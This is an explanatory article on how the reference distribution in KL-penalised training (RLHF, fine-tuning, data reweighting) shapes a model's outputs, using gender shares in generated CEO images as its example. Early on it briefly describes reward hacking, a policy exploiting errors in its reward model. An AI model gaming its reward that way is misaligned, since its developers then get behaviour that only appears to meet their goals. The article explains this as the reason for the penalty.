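# Choosing the reference distribution that corrective training penalties pull a model toward

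## What a corrective penalty is and what it can pull toward

A corrective penalty is a term in a model's training objective that grows as the model's outputs move away from another distribution of outputs, called the *reference distribution*, the reference or the anchor. Developers use such penalties either to hold a model near something they already trust while they change its behaviour in another respect, or to move it off a habit they dislike and toward a mix they prefer. The mathematics is much the same for both uses, and both require somebody to pick the reference.

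Suppose an image generator draws a woman for 10% of "a CEO" prompts and a man for the rest, and its developer wants to correct this. The developer could pull it toward any of several references. The training pictures might show 20% women, and an earlier version of the generator might have drawn 15%. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compares the output of image models with labour statistics, which put women at 31% of US chief executives in 2023. Equal shares would mean 50%. Each reference is usable, and each pulls the generator toward a different share of women.

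Real systems are skewed enough to make the example reasonable. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that 77.5% of the CEOs were men in a set of 50 images per profession from each generator. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available family of image generators; 76.4% showed men, rising to 97–100% for programmers. Language models can skew the other way. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six current models to invent a US CEO 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0% of chief executives (on newer figures) and 49.8% of US residents, and equal shares would make them 50%. A correction toward the workforce would increase the share of women in the image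 models' outputs and reduce it in the language models' outputs.

### Models as distributions, and how training changes them

An image generator gives a different picture each time it runs on the same prompt, so its behaviour on "a CEO" is a set of probabilities over all the pictures it could draw. Sorting those pictures into two groups gives the 90/10 split. Estimating that split takes many samples. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, describes running each prompt 400 times per model. Language models likewise assign probabilities to sequences of text. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input is called a *policy*.

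Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a *loss*. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text in the data. In the two-bin example, the model gave 90% to a man and 10% to a woman, so the loss would be 0.11 for a man and 2.30 for a woman. If 30% of the examples are women, the average loss is lowest when the model gives a woman a probability of 30%. A model with only this kind of training is a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues with the same loss on a smaller set of examples that developers have picked or written, typically good answers to instructions.

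A *reward* is a score for a finished output, and reinforcement learning raises the average score. The best-known use of it on language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, breaks into three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, people choose between them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The standard formula turns a gap between two scores into a probability: a gap of zero means a coin flip, and a gap of one means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.
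3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model to score well, with a penalty for moving away from a reference.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, reward model training on about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts.

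### The penalised objective

The third stage has a standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an output and π the policy in training. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's outputs. *D* is the distance between the policy and the reference, π_ref. The *penalty weight* β sets how much each unit of distance subtracts from the reward, so the smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference to increase the reward. Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that this form stays the same when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of from human preferences.

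Bista's reason for including the second term is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that maximises it without restraint will exploit its errors, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a reason that would apply even if the reward were perfect. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or shares it among outputs tied for the top. If every picture of a woman scores 1 and every picture of a man scores 0, maximising reward alone leads to 100% women. A score attached to single pictures can't express a share like 30%, so in this objective any mix between the extremes comes from the penalty and depends on the reference.

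### KL divergence, in both directions

The usual choice for *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it isn't a true distance, though people call it one.

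Suppose the developer rounds the workforce figure and takes 70% men, 30% women as the reference, while the generator still draws 90/10. With the reference first (the *forward* direction):

KL(70/30 ‖ 90/10) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 ≈ 0.154 nats

With the model first (the *reverse* direction):

KL(90/10 ‖ 70/30) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 ≈ 0.116 nats

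The forward direction averages over the reference's outputs, so it penalizes the model for leaving out what the reference contains. The large positive term here comes from the missing women. The reverse direction averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes the model for producing what is rare in the reference, here the surplus of men.

At 90/10 the two numbers are fairly close, but they differ greatly in extreme cases. If the generator stops drawing women altogether, the forward divergence is infinite, while the reverse one rises only to 0.357. If the generator instead matches the reference except that 1% of its pictures show a cartoon dog, which the reference never contains, the reverse divergence is infinite and the forward one is about 0.01. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image models, makes the general argument for the first case, though its statement that a policy under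 the reverse direction can collapse "without penalty" is too strong. The missing outputs add nothing to the sum, but their probability moves to other outputs, whose terms add up to the 0.357 in the first case.

RLHF normally uses reverse KL. Fan and Lambert both derive that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimizing forward KL, which puts the data distribution first. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out the reward objective with either direction, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) covers a wider family of distances that includes both. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results from reverse KL when training a small language model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task needed. This result supports using reverse KL for problems with one right answer, but it is little evidence for which direction to use when generating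 pictures of CEOs.

The labels "forward" and "reverse" depend on which distribution is the reference and which is the model being trained. If the reference is the old 90/10 generator and training has moved the new one to 70/30, the RLHF-style penalty is the 0.154 figure. Sorting outputs into bins can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Two generators that both draw 70/30 have zero divergence on gender but may still differ a lot in the ages, clothes and offices they draw, and an RLHF penalty measures those differences too.

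### Three kinds of reference

An *empirical reference* comes from observed data, such as a training set or population statistics. A *reference policy* is another model, usually frozen, whose output probabilities the penalty uses. Lambert reports that it is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. A *normative target* is a distribution that someone chose because they think outputs should match it. For example, *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) uses a loss that pulls the distribution of attributes such as gender across generated images toward proportions the user specifies. One training run can use more than one kind of reference. InstructGPT's objective penalised distance from a reference model and also rewarded high probability on documents from the original training data.

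The awkward cases are the ones where the label depends on what you ask about.

A base model has learned only to predict its training data, and is better thought of as a compressed copy of that data, with copying errors. If 80% of the training pictures show men but 90% of the base generator's pictures do, a penalty toward the base generator pulls the policy toward 90%. Developers still have a practical reason to use the base model as the reference. Fan's derivation assumes that the reference gives some probability to everything the policy can produce, which a model does. A raw dataset gives zero probability to every picture it doesn't contain, and a generator draws new pictures nearly every time, so the reverse divergence from the dataset would be infinite.

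Deciding to match workforce statistics is a normative choice, even though the statistics themselves are empirical. Zheng and colleagues mark this distinction by using "reference" for the record of what a population looks like and "target" for a distribution that someone adopts as the standard. (In the penalty formula, "reference" covers both.) They argue that workforce shares result from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and that measuring those shares accurately does not show that invented characters should reproduce them. A developer building a labour-market simulation has a good reason to match workforce shares, but one choosing a default for "a CEO" needs a further argument, whether the default follows workforce, resident or equal shares.

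Even the number itself can depend on hidden choices. Gupta and Brown's workforce figure for "cleaner" is 46% women, a weighted average of the figures for janitors (about 29%) and for maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Workforce statistics can't settle which of those jobs the prompt means.

The fine-tuned model in the RLHF pipeline is mixed in a different way. It is a reference policy in form, but people wrote or selected its demonstrations according to some idea of a good answer, so staying close to it means staying close to their judgement. A developer could go further by fine-tuning the CEO generator on a hand-built set of half men and half women, then freezing the result and using it as the reference policy for later training. The code would be the same as for any other frozen model, but the developer would still need to justify choosing equal shares.

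### Other ways to get the same picture mix

A change in what a model produces is weak evidence about its reference, because several other things can move the mix.

This example uses the original 90/10 generator as the reference, the same reward as before (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), and a penalty weight of one. The table compares three possible results of training, and its last three columns give the value of the whole objective.

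| Generator after training | Expected reward | KL from 90/10 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.154 | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.37 | −0.01 | −0.52 |

Among these three, equal shares score best at β = 0.25, roughly the workforce mix scores best at β = 1, and the generator's original mix scores best at β = 2. A formula gives the exact optimum for any β. Someone who saw only the 50/50 generator might well conclude that its developer had aimed for equal shares, even though nobody had put that number in the objective. Changing the reward would also change the result. If pictures of women scored 2 instead of 1, the pull away from the reference would double.

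Output filters select from a model's samples without changing the model. Korbak and colleagues describe the simplest version, which discards an unacceptable sample and draws again. To change a 90/10 split of men to women into 70/30, an operator keeps every picture of a woman and discards about 74% of the pictures of men, so the model has to draw three pictures for each one shown. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) develops this sort of correction for generators that the operator can sample from but can't retrain.

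Prompt rewriting can change the mix of pictures without retraining the image model. In the system described in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026), the user declares a target mix, a language model writes a version of the prompt for each group, and the system divides the requested number of pictures among those versions in proportion. For 100 CEOs at 70/30, it would use 70 prompts that specify a man and 30 that specify a woman. This method has a target distribution in the full normative sense but no training penalty. Rewriting can also create the skew. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) finds that the built-in instructions some image systems use to expand short prompts can add demographic defaults that the user never asked for. If those instructions cause the 90/10 skew, a penalty on the image model corrects the wrong component.

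Separating these cases requires sampling the model without its filter and rewriter. If the generator goes back to 90/10, its weights were never corrected, and anyone who obtains them also gets the old mix. Outsiders often can't run this check on a commercial product, which complicated the 2024 dispute over how Google's Gemini depicted people.

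## How the reference distribution shapes the trained model

An image generator draws men 90% of the time and women 10% of the time. If a developer trains it with a reward of 1 for each picture of a woman and a penalty of weight β = 1 that pulls it toward its original distribution, it should end up drawing women 23% of the time. This figure comes from a formula for the best policy under the penalised objective. The formula depends only on the reference distribution, the reward and β, so a developer can calculate the effect of a given reference before training.

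### Deriving the best policy

Fix one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to output y. With the usual reverse KL penalty, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Both sums average over the policy's own outputs, so they combine into one. Taking −β outside gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

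The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back in turns the objective into

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\ln Z$$

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so training can only change the first term. That term is never above zero, and it reaches zero exactly when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the reference multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a slightly more general form of this derivation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

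For the CEO generator at β = 1, the weight on men stays at 0.9 and the weight on women rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272. Dividing by the total, 1.172, gives 77% men and 23% women. The optimum is 15% women at β = 2 and 86% at β = 0.25. A developer who wanted to match the 30% workforce share could use β ≈ 0.74, but only with this reference. If the reference drew 15% women instead of 10%, the same β would give 40%.

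All pictures of women get the same reward here, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If 90% of the women in the reference distribution's pictures are young, 90% will still be young after the correction. The reward changes only the attributes it scores, and the reference distribution determines the rest.

The formula describes the distribution that training should produce, but the actual result may differ. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the formula assumes the model can represent any distribution and training finds the global optimum. Neither assumption quite holds in practice, and some of the disputes below depend on the difference between the predicted and actual results.

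### The reference as a Bayesian prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalises to get a posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference. They take a yes-or-no event, such as "this sentence is inoffensive", and set the reward to the logarithm of its probability given the sentence. At β = 1, the best policy is then the reference model's distribution over sentences, conditional on the sentence being inoffensive. If the reference writes sentence A three times as often as B, and A has a 50% chance of being inoffensive while B is certain to be, the trained model should write A 1.5 times as often as B. A flat ban on swearing is the extreme case, where the likelihood is 0 for any text with a swear word and 1 for the rest, so all the clean text keeps its relative frequencies.

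Korbak and colleagues like this reading because it separates two ways training can go wrong. The developer may have defined the wrong target distribution, or training may have failed to reach it. A better optimiser helps only with the second problem and makes the first worse.

I would not lean on the word "prior" too heavily, though.

 

In statistics, a prior records what someone believed before seeing the evidence, whereas developers usually choose a reference model because they already have it. Training is also literally a Bayesian update only when the reward is a log-probability and β is 1. Any other β counts the evidence 1/β times, so at β = 0.001 it counts a thousand times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in one large set of RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL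 divergence from the starting model.

### Comparing two outputs

Z is the same for every output, so it cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 70 to 30, and the reward model has learned this perfectly. Under the standard conversion between scores and preferences, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so at β = 1 training multiplies the reference odds of A by 7/3. The trained model therefore matches the 70/30 split only if the reference gives A and B equal probability. If the reference gives A 90% and B 10%, the trained odds of A are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, or about 95/5. If it gives A 10% and B 90%, the odds are 7 to 27, or about 21/79, and the model usually gives the answer that most people like less.

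The table shows the share of A for other penalty weights.

| Reference (A/B) | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 93% | 95% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50/50 | 60% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 10/90 | 15% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |

Lowering β overcomes a reference that favors the less popular answer, but it overshoots. At β = 0.1, the 30% who prefer B have practically no influence on the output, whichever reference the developer picked. A β of about 0.28 would turn the 10/90 reference into a 70/30 output, but another pair of answers with different reference odds would need a different β.

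When two outputs earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the odds between them are the same in the trained model as in the reference. If those odds are 90 to 10, they stay 90 to 10 at every β above zero. Equal rewards are common because an automatic checker typically gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to everything else.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues base their argument against the KL penalty on this dependence. They call the extreme case, in which the answer a minority prefers almost disappears, *preference collapse*. Earlier researchers mostly attributed it to the reward model, which can overfit limited data or fail to represent conflicting preferences with a single score. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model, because the formula still contains the reference's factor when the reward is exact.

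The reference also shapes the optimum under other divergences. The *f-divergences*, which include KL, average a convex function of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities. For each of them, the optimum is the reference times a function that rises with the reward. With reverse KL, that function is an exponential, which matches the exponential in the standard preference model. With the others, the function generally doesn't match, so they would not reproduce the 70/30 split even if the reference were 50/50.

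Xiao and colleagues then work backwards from the policy they want, which is proportional to exp(reward). They replace the KL penalty with an unknown function of the output's own probability, set the derivative of the objective to zero at the desired policy, and solve the resulting differential equation. The solution is −ln π(y), plus terms that don't change the optimum. The average of −ln π(y) over the policy's outputs is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the outputs are, so their *preference-matching* objective is reward plus entropy, with entropy given a weight of exactly one.

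Adding entropy at that weight is equivalent to a KL penalty at β = 1 toward the uniform distribution over all possible outputs, so the method still has a reference, though a very strange one for language. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, which the reward model never learned to score. Trained this way, OPT-1.3B had a *perplexity* (roughly the number of options it chooses among at each token) of 2,343.56, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. The increase was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 5.48 to 7.15.

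Their fix is a conditional version that brings back the reference model. It applies the entropy term only to responses that the reference gives at least a threshold probability, and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. To test it, they generated pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's relative preference within each pair and the reward model's, where lower is better. The table shows results for the best threshold they tried in each setting.

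| Model | β | Divergence, KL penalty | Divergence, conditional matching | Mean length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 1.85 → 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 1.84 → 1.57 |

The headline improvements of 29% and 41% are the drops from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT. Each is the model's largest gain across values of β, and the two gains come from different values. The improvement is consistent across settings, but the responses also roughly doubled in length, and entropy fell even though the method adds an entropy term to keep responses varied.

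The measurement also compares particular strings, while an opinion can be worded in a huge number of ways. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's preference within a pair of responses was usually close to 0 or 1. They suspect this is due to response length, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, so a longer response is nearly always far less likely. But an opinion's probability is the sum over all its wordings, so a model can strongly favour one string over another without neglecting the opinion behind the second. The same issue affects the even reference. If view A has three good wordings and view B has one, a policy that matches a 70/30 preference for each wording of A over the wording of B expresses view A 87.5% of the time.

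Xiao and colleagues want a model to match a preference split such as 70/30 only when the prompt has no single correct answer. If 30% of people prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, there is no reason for the model to give that answer 30% of the time.

### Does the KL penalty cause the loss of diversity?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues find that, with common settings, the optimal solution to the penalised objective often isn't diverse, so even perfect optimisation wouldn't produce a diverse model. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, but their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better answer becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, a correct answer that the reference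 rarely gives stays rare. The two papers are mathematically compatible, because Korbak and colleagues compare training with the penalty to training without it, and the penalty does preserve more fluency and diversity if β is large enough.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to insert errors into correct steps of mathematical solutions and another to catch them, and penalise both for moving away from their starting policies. They argue that a starting policy with *full support*, meaning some probability on every possible output, guarantees an optimum with full support and hence no collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. The optimum does have full support, since an exponential is never zero, but full support allows an output to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which means it will never be seen in practice. GX-Chen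 and colleagues count a solution as diverse only if all the high-reward outputs have high probability, which is the more useful definition for anyone who samples from the model.

Juneja and colleagues also add an entropy bonus, which probably does more for diversity than full support does. With weight η on entropy, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right)$$

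If η equals β and two outputs have the same reward, reference odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1, so a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. But the bonus flattens the reference everywhere, including over gibberish.

### Adjusting the reward to cancel the reference

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective fix, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, the algorithm finds the one that the reference considers most likely, z, and gives every good output y the adjusted reward

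$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\,\big(\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The added term cancels the reference's factor in the formula, so all good outputs get equal probability at the optimum, while outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. For two correct answers with reference odds of 90/10, the rarer one gets a bonus of β ln 9. At β = 0.001 the bonus is only 0.0022, but it moves the optimum from 90/10 to 50/50.

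They tested MARA on three tasks:

- **Choosing 1 or 2.** They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick one of the two numbers at random, with either answer earning full reward. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split.
- **Creative questions.** With Qwen3-1.7B, the score from a separate reward model rose from about 1.3 under two standard algorithms to 1.45 with the reverse KL version of MARA and 1.60 with the forward version. The mean number of distinct answers rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25, so the smaller gain could be noise. Diversity of meaning did not improve: it was about 0.19 under every trained version, below the untrained model's 0.22.
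- **Drug design.** The number of unique high-scoring molecules rose by about 4% at the looser quality threshold and 11–12% at the stricter one. Broader measures of chemical variety barely changed.

The flat result on meaning is roughly what one would expect, because MARA evens out the probabilities of good strings, many of which are rewordings of each other.

In the first experiment, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the likelier answer under the base model, which implies that some settled on 2. The formula doesn't explain those runs. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's odds, so no run should have ended up with only the less likely answer. Something during training must have led them there.

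### Expected reward as the cause

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an account of that push. They analyse training on reward alone, in small continuous steps. Let an output's *advantage*, a, be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The odds between outputs i and j then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

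The probabilities appear because a policy learns more from the outputs it samples more often. If two correct answers have equal rewards and some other answers are wrong, both correct answers have the same positive advantage. The more likely one gets the larger update, which widens its lead and makes its next update larger still. A chance lead early in training could therefore decide which answer the policy keeps producing, as seems to have happened with the 1s and 2s.

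The claim that probability ratios diverge exponentially is too strong when outputs have equal rewards. If every output has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the odds don't change. If some outputs are wrong, the advantage shared by the correct ones shrinks as the wrong ones disappear, so the drift slows as training succeeds.

Sinha and colleagues also say that a KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure toward collapse. This conflicts with the closed-form result from GX-Chen and colleagues. For any β above zero, the penalised objective has a single optimum, where answers with equal reward keep their reference odds. But with a tiny β, the pull back toward the reference is weak, and training may stop long before it has had much effect. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe something real about the course of training, even though GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the optimum.

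The proposed remedy divides each output's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of outputs that are sampled often. The policy then settles at probabilities proportional to reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO (a common algorithm that scores each output against a group of others for the same prompt) put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The corrected version covered all four and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

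Making the target distribution proportional to reward requires a reward with a meaningful zero, because adding 1 to every score changes the target even though the gaps between scores stay the same. A reward model trained on human comparisons learns only those gaps, so this method suits rewards from checkers and laboratory measurements better than RLHF.

### Whether another divergence would help

Other researchers blame reverse KL specifically. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that when models are trained on automatically checked problems, their accuracy on a single attempt rises, but the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct often falls. They argue for other f-divergences as a remedy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL's "mode-seeking" behaviour, its supposed tendency to settle on one cluster of good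 outputs, and proposes an approximation to forward KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the mode-seeking story comes from models too simple to fit their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target under either direction. They also show that a forward KL penalty on a reward objective has its own optimum, which is proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

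where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Tied outputs keep their reference odds here too, so changing the direction of the penalty can't rescue a rare correct answer.

When rewards differ, though, the direction of the KL penalty matters a good deal. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, with β = 0.001. The second answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ under reverse KL, but about 0.5%, or one in 200 samples, under forward KL. Forward KL still concentrates heavily on the first answer, and GX-Chen and colleagues are right that it doesn't guarantee diversity. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) emphasizes the type of penalty more than the 2025 version did, listing it among the things that define the target.

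The closed-form optimum does not explain the pattern that worries Li and colleagues. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimum raises the total probability of a correct answer on every training prompt where the reference sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts should then rise too. If it falls, either training missed the optimum or learning on some prompts hurt performance on others. A different divergence could plausibly help with both problems. A forward penalty keeps pulling the policy back toward answers it has stopped producing, whereas reverse KL estimated from the policy's own samples gets no direct signal from those answers. This argument is about how training behaves, so it can be correct even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the optimum.

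### Longer training does not dilute the reference

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, point out that more training does not overwhelm the reference. The reference is a factor in the target distribution, so further training only brings the policy closer to a distribution that contains it. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, enough data overwhelms the prior, but extra training steps add no evidence. A lower β or larger reward gaps do give the evidence more weight, but they don't change the relative probabilities of outputs with equal reward. To change those, a developer has to alter the reward, replace the reference during training or drop the penalty.

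Putting more weight on the reward also affects how quickly the model learns and how accurate it becomes. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the reward gap divided by β set to 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy levelled off sooner at higher ratios, but at the lowest ratio learning was slower and final accuracy was lower. Their method, *reward budgeting*, shares a fixed total reward among the correct answers to a prompt, so each correct answer earns less as the model gets better at that prompt.

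Dropping the penalty made little difference to accuracy in their tests. Qwen3-8B's average score under GRPO across five benchmarks rose from 59.87% to 60.27% without it, while reward budgeting with the penalty in place added 6.66 points. But accuracy is a poor measure of the mix of correct answers, and the reference model still influences that mix after the penalty is removed. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so it initially samples answers with the reference's probabilities. Sinha and colleagues' equation implies that the correct answers that start out more likely then tend to increase their lead over the others.

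## Using data as the reference

The usual loss in generative training already penalises forward KL divergence from the data, so there is no separate penalty term. The data serves as the reference, and developers can change that reference by editing the data.

The edit can also be a matter of degree. If the data have distribution p and the developer multiplies each example's loss by a weight w(y), the model with the lowest average loss is

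$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,w(y')}$$

The optimum for training on weighted data has the same form as the optimum in RLHF, with the data in place of the reference policy and the weight in place of exp(reward/β). Deleting an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If 20% of the CEO pictures in a training set show women, giving the pictures of women a weight of 1.71 moves the optimum to 30% women, and deleting half of the pictures of women moves it to 11%.

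### How safety filters changed DALL·E 2's data

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had made such an edit by accident. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, the company removed those with graphic violence or sexual content. It set its filters to catch nearly all such pictures, because it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures didn't break any rule.

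To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The second copy drew less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women and the second drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexualised settings more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women, and that the filters themselves might also be biased. Consistent with this, filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

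Those counts are too small to fully explain the CEO pictures. If 20% of the CEO pictures showed women, and the filters removed women and men at those average rates, the share of women would fall only to 18.6%. Either the filters removed a much larger share of pictures of female CEOs than of women in general, or something in training or sampling magnified the shift.

### Deriving the correction weights

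OpenAI illustrates its remedy with a dataset of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining pictures are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Doubling the loss on every dog picture has the same effect as showing each one twice, which brings the reference back to 50/50.

Real pictures don't sort themselves into two species, so every picture needs its own weight. Let p_U(x) and p_F(x) be the probabilities of picture x in the unfiltered and filtered data. The weighted filtered data match the unfiltered data if w(x) = p_U(x)/p_F(x), because p_F(x)·w(x) then equals p_U(x). Nobody can calculate either probability for a photograph, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI drew equal numbers of pictures from the two datasets and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each came from. By Bayes' rule, the ideal prediction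 is

$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p_U(x)}{p_U(x)+p_F(x)}$$

and dividing it by P(filtered | x) leaves exactly the ratio needed:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_U(x)}{p_F(x)}$$

A picture with an 80% probability of being from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the toy example, the probability is 0.6 for a dog and about 0.43 for a cat, which gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75, so dogs again count twice as much as cats.

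The method would not have worked with a very accurate classifier. Every picture in the filtered data is also in the unfiltered data, and the filters kept about 95% of the total, so the true ratio is about 0.95 for every remaining picture. A classifier that reproduced the filters exactly would give all of these pictures the same weight, which has no effect on training. It would give high weights only to the deleted pictures, which are not in the training data. OpenAI therefore kept the classifier weak, using a linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Such a classifier can detect that a broad kind of picture has become rarer, but it can't identify the individual pictures the filters would remove. The remaining pictures of that kind get extra weight to make up for the missing ones, which restores the mix of broad categories without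 restoring the explicit content.

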